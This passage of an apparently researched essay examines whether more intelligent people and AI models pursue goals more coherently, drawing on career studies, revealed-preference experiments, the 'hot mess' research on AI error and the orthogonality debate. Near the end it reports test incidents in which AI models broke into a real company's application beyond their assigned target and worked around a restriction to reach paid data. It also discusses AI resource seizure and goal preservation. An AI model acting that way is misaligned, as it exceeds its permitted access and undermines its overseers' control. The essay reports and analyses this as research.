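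The reversal could also be real. Suppose that specialising early makes a good career more likely but an extraordinary one less likely, because people who commit early are less likely to find their ideal field. Specialists' adult performance might then average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, while other people's averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. About 3.0% of specialists would score above 2, compared with 2.3% of others, but only 0.09% of specialists would score above 3, compared with 0.13% of others. The existing data can't distinguish this effect from selection.

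Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, accepts that most adult stars were not young stars and that late developers are common at the top. It does not accept that early success or early specialisation holds people back, since a negative link within an elite sample cannot show this. The findings it accepts are still relevant to goal fixation, because they indicate that many people have reached the very top without devoting their childhood to one pursuit.

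### Exploring, then focusing

Studies of whole careers show when breadth and focus occur. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2021) examined hot streaks, periods of a few years in which a person produces unusually successful work, among about 20,000 scientists, 4,000 film directors and 2,000 artists. It measured success by citations for scientists, film ratings for directors and auction prices for artists, and used computer analysis to track how much each person's topics or style varied.

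Before a hot streak, people tended to work on a wider variety of things than usual, and once it began, they became more focused than usual. Jackson Pollock, for instance, tried several styles before the few years in which he made his famous drip paintings. People who explored without focusing afterwards, or who focused without having explored, were not especially likely to have a hot streak.

Güllich and colleagues cite this research in support of breadth, but it supports later focus just as much. It also avoids some of the selection problem in their work, because it compares different periods in the same person's career. But it is observational, so success could cause focus as well as follow from it. For example, an artist may focus on a style because it has started to sell. The samples also include only people with careers of at least ten years, which leaves out anyone who explored for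 so long that they had to find another job.

Exploring new areas puts scientists at a disadvantage. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers' new work departed from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals cited in the new work with those the researchers had cited before. A chemist who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one who cites an entirely different set scores 1.

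The analysis covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. According to Nature Asia, researchers who moved further from their earlier work had more trouble getting published, received fewer citations and were less likely to produce a paper in the top 5% for citations. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test, because many scientists switched to studying it at short notice. Papers about COVID-19 generally had a high impact, but those by people from distant fields had much less impact. Hill and colleagues found the penalty across fields, career stages and levels of productivity, so struggling researchers looking for a fresh start do not fully explain it.

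Changing fields could still be a good choice over a whole career, even if each new paper carries a penalty. A physicist who moves into biology may do badly with her first papers there and well with later ones. Because she has a record in biology by then, the later papers count as small moves, and their success is not credited to the original switch. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), similarly complains that an earlier version of the paper did not explore the benefits of changing direction enough, and mentions the timing of rewards as another possible explanation.

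People who switch fields before they have a reputation to lose can also be at a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. About 38.5% of the applicants wanted to study a different subject from that of their last degree. Among applicants with similar grades, test scores and backgrounds, those making an average-sized switch were 5.3% less likely to get a place, a drop of 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%. Switchers who enrolled also took longer to graduate.

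People who switched subject did not publish more or receive more citations, and were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their year for citations. This is evidence against the idea that breadth is a risky choice that raises the chance of exceptional success. If anything, selection should have favoured the switchers, because those who got in despite the penalty probably had other strengths. But being in the top fifth of doctoral students is far less exceptional than winning a Nobel Prize, and any advantage might take decades to appear. The study also compares switchers with other students, so it can't show whether a particular student would have done better by not switching.

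The results for hot streaks and for changes of field can be reconciled. Scientists who vary their topics usually move to closely related ones, as when a cell biologist studies a new protein, so most of what they know remains useful. The largest penalties are for moves that make this knowledge useless. A scientist could do well by exploring nearby topics, finding a promising one and then concentrating on it for years.

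### Several disciplines, one goal

None of this research measured what people ultimately wanted. The girl in the model who tries three sports might care only about winning an Olympic medal, and play tennis and basketball only to find out whether she should be a rower. An observer who counted her activities would class her as a broad athlete, even though she has a single goal. Another girl might play the same three sports because she enjoys all of them, and reluctantly choose rowing when she no longer has time for all three.

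The three explanations that Güllich and colleagues offer for early breadth would each give a single-minded person a reason to be broad, since such a person would want to find the right field, learn how to learn, and avoid burning out. Refusing to try anything else is rigidity about method, which usually makes a goal harder to reach. Early breadth among top performers is therefore evidence against the value of rigidity and early commitment, but it is weak evidence about how many things they care about for their own sake.

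Hobbies are somewhat better evidence on that point. *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, a press release from Güllich's university, RPTU, gives the example of Albert Einstein and his violin. Einstein loved music and presumably did not play Mozart to improve his physics. But if he had found that it helped him think, he would have had two reasons to play, and a biographer could not easily tell how much each one mattered. Researchers could ask people whether they would keep up an activity if it did nothing for their main work, but they do not seem to have asked large numbers of top performers.

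## Do more intelligent people act more coherently?

A person's many pursuits may all serve a single goal, and even someone with many goals may choose between them consistently. According to the coherence argument, sufficiently advanced agents will choose consistently. If the same tendency exists within the human range of intelligence, more intelligent people should make contradictory choices less often.

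Researchers have looked for this pattern in people, animals, companies and AI models, but they have used the word "coherence" for three different things.

| Kind of coherence | What it means | Someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent choices | A person's choices fit one stable set of preferences | A man who pays to swap his tea for coffee, then pays to swap back |
| Apparent single goal | Everything a person does seems to serve one aim | A surgeon who also breeds orchids and sings in a band |
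| Repeated errors | A person who goes wrong does so in the same direction each time | A darts player who misses on every side of the target |

A person can be coherent in one of these senses without the others. A darts player whose throws always land ten centimetres too far left makes very consistent errors, but she may also have a dozen hobbies and keep changing her mind about whether she prefers tea or coffee. Of these senses, only appearing to pursue a single goal is close to exclusivity.

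### A test for consistent choices

Economists judge consistency by comparing what people choose with what else they could have afforded. Suppose a man has £10 to spend on tea and cake on each of two days, and the prices change overnight.

| Day | Price of a tea | Price of a cake | He buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 teas, 4 cakes | £10 | £8 |
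| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 teas, 2 cakes | £10 | £8 |

On each day he could have bought the other day's basket and kept £2, so Monday's choice suggests he prefers Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice suggests he prefers Tuesday's. If he always likes having more, no fixed set of preferences can explain both choices.

He has broken a rule called the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The rule also excludes contradictions across longer chains of choices, such as the circular preferences behind the money pump. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices obey the rule, some utility function could have produced them.

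Afriat also devised a score for people who break the rule. Researchers shrink all of a person's budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear, and the score is the fraction of the budgets that remains. The man's contradiction lasts as long as each day's budget is more than the £8 that the other day's basket costs. It disappears when the budgets shrink from £10 to £8, so his score is 0.80. Someone with no contradictions scores 1.

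The man may simply have craved cake on Monday and tea on Tuesday. The test assumes that tastes stay the same, so experimenters usually present all the choices in one session.

### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a test of this kind to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing a budget between two accounts. They knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely. The relative price of points in the two accounts changed between choices.

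The average score was 0.881, so a typical participant's budgets would have had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions. *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* simulated 25,000 people choosing at random in a similar experiment, and they averaged only 0.60. The comparison is rough because the score for random choice depends on the number of choices and the prices, but ordinary people are clearly much more consistent than if they chose at random, and less consistent than the theory requires.

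Better-educated participants scored 2.6 percentage points higher than less educated ones, and people with high incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with low incomes. The largest gap was between young and old, at 5.1 points. In an earlier experiment, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, although they made 50 choices and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves. Education might explain their high average, but they also took the test in a laboratory, where they may have paid more attention.

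Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with household wealth, using the score of the person most involved in each household's finances. Among households with similar incomes, education and occupations, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more wealth, depending on the analysis. The association barely changed when they also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk or conscientiousness.

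The main analysis covered only 517 households, which reported their own wealth. Its estimate of 18% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%, so the true link could be weak or very strong. Wealth could also make people more consistent, since people with more money get more practice at managing it. Housing is one plausible way that consistency could increase wealth, because people with higher consistency scores were more likely to own a home and Dutch tax rules strongly favoured homeowners.

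Wealth is closer to achievement than to intelligence, because it depends on luck and inheritance as well as on decisions. To find out whether intelligent people choose more consistently, researchers need to test the same people for both intelligence and consistency of choice.

### Consistency and test scores

Some of the Dutch participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Among the 467 people who took both tests, reflection scores correlated with consistency at 0.19. If you pick two of these people at random, the one with the higher reflection score will be more consistent about 56% of the time.

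The reflection test measures only part of general intelligence. In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) gave a standard non-verbal IQ test to about 1,000 people training to drive lorries for an American company. The trainees also made a series of choices between the same lottery and a certain payment that kept rising. Someone who prefers a certain $4 to the lottery should also prefer a certain $5, so a consistent person switches from the lottery to the payment at most once. A similar series offered smaller payments soon or larger ones later.

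Trainees in the top quarter for IQ were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to choose consistently between the lottery and the payments, and about 15% more likely to choose consistently between earlier and later payments. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income and personality.

Later experiments also suggest, though not strongly, that more intelligent people act more coherently. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found a correlation of 0.12 between the consistency of people's 15 decisions and their scores on a 16-question ability test. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) applied a stricter standard, requiring choices to fit the expected-utility formula. People who answered at least two of the three reflection questions correctly came closer to meeting it than those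 who answered fewer correctly.

Unreliable measures could make these correlations look smaller than they are. A person's score may depend not only on how they usually choose but also on whether they were tired or slipped with the mouse. But the same person may also be much more consistent in some tasks than in others. Choi and colleagues had data on 624 people who had taken part in another experiment, which estimated how often each person chose at random instead of following their preferences. The two measures of consistency correlated at only 0.18, so each predicted the other about as weakly as the reflection test did.

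More intelligent people seem to make somewhat more consistent choices, as one would expect from the coherence argument. But the tendency is too weak to reveal much about an individual, and intelligent people still contradict themselves.

Burks and colleagues also found that trainees with higher IQs were more willing to wait for a larger payment and to accept a risk when the odds were good. This is some evidence that intelligence and preferences are at least somewhat correlated, although patience and risk-taking affect how people pursue almost any goal. Burks and colleagues suggest that complicated options, such as a lottery or a payment next month, are harder to evaluate, and that people avoid what they can't evaluate clearly. If so, some of the apparent impatience of people with lower scores might come from difficulty evaluating the delayed payment.

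The same trainees provide a rare test of persistence outside the laboratory. The company paid for their training, and anyone who left within a year owed it the money, but more than half left anyway. Trainees with higher IQs tended to stay longer, and a test of planning predicted how long trainees stayed even better than IQ did. Those who stayed may have been better at choosing a job they could keep, rather than more attached to it. Quitting was expensive, and trainees who were good at planning may have foreseen whether they could tolerate weeks away from home.

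### Consistent choices with one goal or many

A person can pass the revealed-preference test while caring about many things. In the study of physicians' preferences, people divided money between themselves and someone else, and a consistent participant could value both people's payoffs. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* applied the test to moral judgements. Its participants considered 21 scenarios in which moral values conflicted, with up to 152 opportunities for contradiction. It concludes that people's intuitions can balance conflicting values and still be consistent.

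People can also pass the test by caring about one thing to an absurd degree. In the Dutch experiment, 29 people put all their points in the same account almost every time, whatever the prices. Someone who always does this gets a perfect score, because the choices fit a utility function that counts only the points in that account. But each account was equally likely to pay out, so it made no sense to favour one when its points cost more. These people looked extremely single-minded, yet they sacrificed money. They may have just wanted to finish quickly.

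Choi and colleagues devised a stricter test to detect this. The two accounts were equally likely to pay, so a sensible person should treat them alike. The researchers therefore added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts reversed, and scored the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. A person who always picks the left-hand account does very badly on this version, because in the mirror images the same person always picks the right-hand one.

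A perfect score on the original test doesn't require much thought. A person who always aims for the same number of points in each account will never contradict themselves. Even a worm with about 300 nerve cells can do well. According to *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, it selects its food as if it were maximising utility. The paper points out that passing the test does not show that an animal reasons.

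Intelligence probably helps people act coherently most when the choices are complicated and they care about several things. A worm has few options to compare. Someone deciding between a better-paid job and more time with her children has to weigh money, interest, sleep and affection, and make the same trade-offs the next time the question arises.

### The 2023 survey

*The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a widely discussed 2023 survey by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, concluded that smarter agents tend to be less coherent, where coherence means seeming to pursue a single goal. He doubted that a superintelligent AI would single-mindedly pursue one objective, because humans are apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth and have inconsistent, changing goals.

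Fourteen scientists took part, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them each listed entities of one type: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions. Five participants then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and a separate group of six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis.

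The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. This was true of living creatures, organisations and AI models. At the same level of judged intelligence, participants considered AI models much less coherent than living creatures.

Sohl-Dickstein described this as a pilot study of subjective opinions from a small group with similar backgrounds. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined three criteria: how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Raters thinking about a single goal might consider a company that successfully sells insurance, films and tractors incoherent, while those thinking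 about self-sabotage might consider it coherent.

Simple behaviour can also pass for coherent behaviour. A thermostat behaves as if its goal were to keep a room at 20°C, and nothing it does conflicts with that. But if someone opens a window in January, it will run the heating all day and never close the window, because it has only one response, which happens to serve the goal in ordinary conditions. Sohl-Dickstein raises the related problem that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that people don't understand.

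An invented example shows how this could create the pattern in the survey. One animal has a single goal and spends every day looking for food. Another spends each day on food, play, allies or exploration, depending on the weather, and chooses each equally often. An observer who doesn't know how the weather matters can predict the first animal's activity every time, but the second's only a quarter of the time. The second animal therefore looks much less coherent, even if it always makes the same choice in the same weather.

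The choice of entities may also have affected the results. Participants listed well-known institutions, and an institution may owe its fame either to very capable people or to a strong common purpose. This could create a negative correlation between capability and common purpose, as selection did among Downey's volleyball players. The same could be true of well-known people. This explanation is less convincing for animals such as the sea anemone, which don't have to achieve anything to be listed.

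The survey is weak evidence about differences between people, because Sohl-Dickstein plotted the people together with the animals and the ranking of the people relied on the reputations of a few celebrities. The survey also doesn't contradict the finding by Burks and colleagues that more intelligent people choose more consistently. A person with wide interests may look scattered to an observer and still make consistent trade-offs among them.

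### Consistent choices in AI models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether more capable language models have more consistent preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, and a utility function described their choices more accurately. These results parallel those for truck drivers and Dutch households, and a model could likewise value many different outcomes and still do well on these tests.

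*Incoherent Values?* (2026) challenges the finding. It tested models on 100 "ladders", each a series of options that change step by step, and checked whether preferences moved steadily in one direction. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the standard model did worse than the smaller Mini version.

| Model | Steady preferences without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
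| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

Reasoning made all three models more consistent, so they were not simply looking up their preferences in a fixed list. But the results on model size conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues. The tests differ, and consistency in AI models may depend on the task, as it seems to in people.

### Errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, followed up the 2023 survey by examining AI models' mistakes. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving unpredictably, and divided the average squared error into two parts:

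error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two models each answer it twice:

- **Model A** answers 12 and 14. Its bias² is 9 and its variance is 1, so its error-incoherence is 1/10, or 10%.
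- **Model B** answers 8 and 14. Its bias² is 1 and its variance is 9, so its error-incoherence is 9/10, or 90%.

Both models have an average squared error of 10. Model A usually goes wrong in the same way, while Model B is unpredictable.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to programming tasks and to questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which were among the leading reasoning models in summer 2025 but are now well out of date.

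The clearest result was that the longer models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but were about as accurate.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that longer attempts may produce more varied answers because of the questions themselves, whichever model is answering. A long argument can make several answers to a question seem plausible, while a short one may do so for only one. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

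The results for model size, which matter more for the link with capability, were mixed.

| Test | Error-incoherence in larger models |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 models, easy general-knowledge questions | Lower |
| Qwen3 models, hardest general-knowledge questions | Similar or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Gemma 3 models, hardest general-knowledge questions | Slightly higher |
| Llama 3 models, hardest general-knowledge questions | No upward trend |
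| Small models trained to imitate an optimiser | Higher |

In the last test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance.

A model's answers can therefore become more accurate and more alike while its error-incoherence rises. If its bias² falls from 50 to 5 and its variance falls from 50 to 20, its total error falls from 100 to 25, but the share of error due to variance rises from 50% to 80%.

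### The dispute over the word "coherence"

The original version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". RobertM objected in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. For example, it would count a nearly perfect model as highly incoherent if its tiny errors were random, and a broken model as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question.

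On the bat-and-ball question, for example, someone who answers 10 cents every time has an error-incoherence of zero. Someone who understands the problem better, and has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents, could have an error-incoherence of 100% if they occasionally slip, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

A comment under the post adds that unpredictable behaviour is sometimes the best policy. For example, a good rock, paper, scissors player picks moves at random, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. This is a good reason for caution in applying the measure to games, but it matters less for exam questions with one right answer.

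RobertM also objected to the paper's emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. One of the researchers disagreed, pointing out in a reply preserved in a later copy of the discussion that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison. However, one of these is the 2023 survey of opinions about a different kind of coherence. The other is the imitation optimiser, whose largest version had only about 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The mixed results came from the third setting, ordinary language models answering questions.

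The researchers conceded the point about terminology. One of them wrote, "I think it's confusing that we used the term 'coherence'", and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligent AI. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* keeps the original wording, but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In an updated blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence as "inconsistent", but they still regard the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence as robust.

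The narrower name may still be too broad. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure that have different causes and need different remedies.

Hägele and colleagues' method could also be used on people. Researchers could give several hundred adults an IQ test, ask them the same difficult questions on several occasions, and calculate how much of each person's error came from bias. The chess experiments suggest that some human errors would be highly systematic, since the same familiar solution misled many players. Such errors would count as coherent on this measure, even though they came from sticking rigidly to a familiar method.

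## What the human evidence implies for the AI arguments

Among people, intelligence is only weakly linked to how they hold their goals. This finding matters more for some arguments about AI than for others.

### Which minds tend to arise

No correlation among people can refute the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Arbital also describes a stronger form of the orthogonality thesis, in which giving an intelligent agent a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. On this view, a paperclip maximiser would need nothing special in its design, because paperclips are easy to reason about. This stronger claim is about designing agents, and people were not designed, so surveys of people provide little evidence about it either.

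Human data are more relevant to which minds tend to arise. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for moving from the claim that a clever agent with strange goals is possible to the claim that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship. According to the paper, they then conclude that making AI share human values is extremely unlikely to work. This last step needs evidence about real minds, and people are one source of it.

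The human correlations are too weak to rule much out, though. Liking for routine correlates at −0.13 with intelligence. If that relationship stayed linear, people four standard deviations above average in intelligence would be about half a standard deviation below average in liking for routine, and about 30% of them would still like routine more than the average person does. Even at ten standard deviations, about 10% would. So if human patterns did extend to AI, they would make a rigid superintelligence less likely but not rare.

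### One goal or many

In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei responded to a common argument that capable AI models will learn to seek power because developers train them on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei objected that this assumes models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". In his account, models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from text, and later training mostly selects among these.

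Amodei did not conclude that the models are safe. He expects some of their odd behaviour to be focused and persistent, and says models are becoming more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks.

*AI agents have contextual utility functions* quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, that "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." He had used a single goal because it made the reasoning easier to explain. His argument depends on the AI having no goal that includes people living happy lives, and he thinks a hundred uncontrolled goals are hardly more likely to include this than one is. He also pointed out that people would seem monomaniacal to a being that cared only about sorting dust into heaps with a prime number of specks, because none of the many things people want is such a heap.

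The dust heaps also show how this kind of AI differs from a person with obsessive passion. The musician who misses a friend's wedding to practise still has the goal she suppressed. An AI that never valued people would have no such goal to suppress, so it might avoid the rumination and conflict that obsessive people report. Like them, it would still be willing to use counterfinal means, because it would give no weight to the goals those means harm.

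A small example shows how an agent with two goals can behave as if it had one. Suppose an AI values paperclips (p) and staples (s), each costs one unit of resources, and its total value is

U = ln(1 + p) + 0.1s.

Because of the natural logarithm, ln, each extra paperclip is worth less than the one before, while every staple is worth 0.1. Once the AI has made p paperclips, another is worth about 1/(1 + p), which falls to 0.1 when p = 9. The AI therefore makes nine paperclips, then makes only staples.

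| Budget | Paperclips | Staples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 18 | 9 | 9 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 999,991 |

The AI's values stay the same, but it looks obsessed with paperclips on a budget of 5, balanced on 18, and obsessed with staples on a million. This supports Yudkowsky's reply. It also means that a person who balances several goals with limited time and money might not do so with a million times as much.

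The example relies on staples never losing their value. The next table shows what happens if they lose value. In the last row, each goal has a ceiling of 1, which the AI approaches but never reaches.

| Value of paperclips and staples | Share spent on staples, budget of 100 | Share spent on staples, budget of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + p) + 0.1s | 91% | 99.999% |
| ln(1 + p) + 0.1 ln(1 + s) | 8% | 9% |
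| (1 − e^(−p/10)) + (1 − e^(−s/1000)) | 53% | 99% |

In the second row, both goals lose value at a similar rate, and the AI keeps dividing its resources in roughly the same proportions however rich it becomes. In the third row, the value of staples approaches its ceiling more slowly, and the AI ends up putting nearly all its resources into them. So an AI whose goals all saturate can still become almost single-minded, depending on how they saturate.

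Ceilings also affect how much risk the AI will take to gain resources. Suppose it has 10,000 units and could try to seize a million, but would lose everything if it failed. With the values in the first row, success would raise its total from about 1,001 to about 100,001, so it should try even if the chance of success is only slightly above 1%. With the values in the third row, it already has 99.997% of the most it could get, so it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 38,000. It would still seize the resources for a tiny gain if there were no risk.

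The example also assumes that the AI always aims for the best possible result. If an AI with the values in the first row settled for a total of 10, it would stop after 9 paperclips and 77 staples and leave the rest of the million units alone.

People's appetites for food and sleep are quickly satisfied, but some people never seem to have enough money or status. The very able adults in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth differed greatly in how much they wanted to work, so high ability doesn't seem to remove the limits on how much people want of one thing. But nobody has observed what people do with resources on the scale Yudkowsky has in mind.

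### Goals that change with the context

*AI agents have contextual utility functions* accepts that the number of goals is irrelevant to Yudkowsky's argument, but argues that "monomaniacal" should describe an agent that doesn't change how much it values an outcome from one context to another. An agent that wants different things in different contexts could begin a dangerous plan and lose interest before finishing.

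The essay argues that few of the possible sets of values an agent could have stay the same across contexts. For example, suppose an agent rates each of three outcomes as good or bad, which allows 2³ = 8 sets of ratings. If it can have a different set in each of four contexts, there are 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, and only 8 of them, or one in 512, use the same ratings throughout. With more outcomes and contexts, the proportion quickly approaches zero. The essay adds that training an AI to do tasks well need not make its values fixed, because training does not constrain what the AI wants in situations that never come up in training.

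Training may favour simple rules that work everywhere, and a single set of values is simpler than thousands. That would weaken this counting argument, which would be strong if developers picked AI models at random. Behaviour may also change while the underlying preferences stay the same. Someone who wants soup in winter and ice cream in summer has not changed their values, because they could have described both preferences in advance. If Bostrom is right that agents have a reason to keep their final goals, an agent that noticed its values were about to change might try to prevent the change.

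The essay also points out that no AI model has spontaneously carried out a long-term plan to destroy humanity, although models know enough to imagine one. This is weak evidence about their goals, because an AI that wanted to destroy humanity but expected to fail would also hold back.

Human evidence gives the essay some support. People's passions often change with their circumstances, and the near-zero correlation between intelligence and grit suggests that more intelligent people are not much more likely to keep the same interests. A mind can therefore be generally intelligent without fixed goals. But this does not show that goals would change in a mind trained to keep them.

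Recent incidents with AI models involve persistence over much shorter periods. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a security exercise in which a model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. In part of the test, it identified an account as unconnected with the exercise and stopped. Axios concluded that the models had remained focused on their assigned tests and were not pursuing goals of their own.

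Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies one of the underlying problems as a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also involve persistence within a task rather than a final goal that lasts from one task to the next. In one case, a model worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. These models resemble the firefighter more than the paperclip maximiser, because they devote themselves to one aim for a short time and change method when blocked. Unlike most firefighters, they sometimes cause harm that a sensible person would have avoided.

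### Harm without coherence

In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, people judged more intelligent entities to be less coherent. This seemed to offer another reason for reassurance, since a superintelligent AI that was a "hot mess" might be unlikely to pursue a harmful goal effectively. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that this argument falsely assumes that an agent can be seriously harmed only by a more coherent one. People behave less consistently than amoebas, but they kill amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain, usually without thinking about them. The US Congress's laws also bind the survey's participants, even though they ranked Congress near the bottom for coherence.

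An incoherent agent can move the world further than a coherent one if it is powerful enough. Suppose one agent pushes the world one unit in the same direction every day. After 10,000 days, it has moved the world 10,000 units. Another agent pushes the world 1,000 units a day, but tosses a coin each day to choose between two opposite directions. Most of its pushes cancel out, but random steps typically cover a distance of the step size times the square root of the number of steps. Over the same period, this agent would typically move the world about 1,000 × √10,000 = 100,000 units, ten times as far as the consistent agent.

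Branwen accepts that incoherence might make a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power suggests, but asks how much less. People normally judge an agent's power by its results, so existing estimates of that power may already reflect its incoherence.

Incoherence matters more for harm that requires a long plan. If a plan has 100 stages and the agent has a 1% chance of abandoning it at each one, it will finish about 37% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it will finish only 0.6% of the time. But an AI that can run many copies of itself could make many attempts. A thousand independent attempts at the 5% rate would produce about six successes, unless someone noticed the failures and intervened. Incoherence gives little protection against accidents, such as the bleach in the drain, because they require no plan.

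Another reply to the survey is that coherence and intelligence will rise together in AI because developers select for both. General competence, in this argument, is intelligence multiplied by coherence. A highly intelligent model that keeps losing track of its task is not much use to a company, so the company will replace it with a more reliable one.

This is compatible with the negative relationship in the survey. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, like the sum of ability and fixation in the worked example on selection. The people selected in that example were well above average on both traits, even though the traits were negatively correlated among them. Similarly, the cleverest of the successful AI models could be the least coherent of them and still be far more coherent than an average model.

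However, developers mostly select for the ability to finish a job, which does not require having only one goal. Employers have long selected people for ability and reliability, and few of the people they hire are fixated on a single goal. But employers choose among people who already have friends, appetites and hobbies, whereas training shapes an AI's motivation as well as its skills. The human comparison shows that an agent can be competent without having only one goal, but it doesn't rule out that training will produce a single-minded AI.

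Selection could favour good behaviour. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that if AI advances slowly and developers delete every model that misbehaves, success and human-friendly values could become correlated, provided the AI is not deceptive. Suppose 20 of 100 models have harmful goals and 10 of those reveal them. Deleting those 10 leaves 90 models, of which 10 (about 11%) still have harmful goals they have not revealed.

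### How fair a sample are people?

A pollster who interviews thousands of people in one village may learn a great deal about the village but little about the country. Statisticians describe the problem with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. For n people from a single group, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how much members of the group resemble each other, from 0 for no more than strangers to 1 for completely. The meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues on personality and intelligence covered 162,636 people. If ρ were 0.1, they would be worth only about 10 independent observations for estimating an average across all possible minds. If it were 0.5, they would be worth 2. Nobody knows the right value for minds, and correlations are more complicated than averages, but surveying more people cannot solve the problem.

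People share several traits that affect goal fixation, including evolved drives such as hunger, tiredness and loneliness. A mathematician who wants to do nothing but mathematics still gets hungry. These drives, which an AI need not have, may explain why complete devotion is rare among clever people, and intelligence may have nothing to do with it.

Second, people have limited time, so an hour spent on chess is an hour they can't spend with friends. Much of the conflict that characterises obsessive passion comes from this limit. An AI could run one copy to play chess and another to talk to its friends. It would still have to divide up its computing power, but people's experience of running out of time would be a poor guide to how it did so.

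Third, people cover a narrow range of intelligence compared with what may be possible, and relationships can change outside the range where researchers measured them. For example, a child who is 110 cm tall at five might grow about 6 cm a year until ten. Extending that rate to age 40 predicts a height of 3.2 metres. Likewise, a weak link between intelligence and flexibility among people could become stronger, disappear or reverse in a superintelligent AI.

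The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope nevertheless argue that people are an underused source of evidence. Researchers have spent years imagining how to build an AI that cares about diamonds, even though some people already care about them. Those people came to do so through some real process, which researchers could in principle discover, whereas an imagined design may not work. Turner and Pope also reject the objection that human psychology is irrelevant because AI will be so much more powerful. They reply that the principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a tonne.

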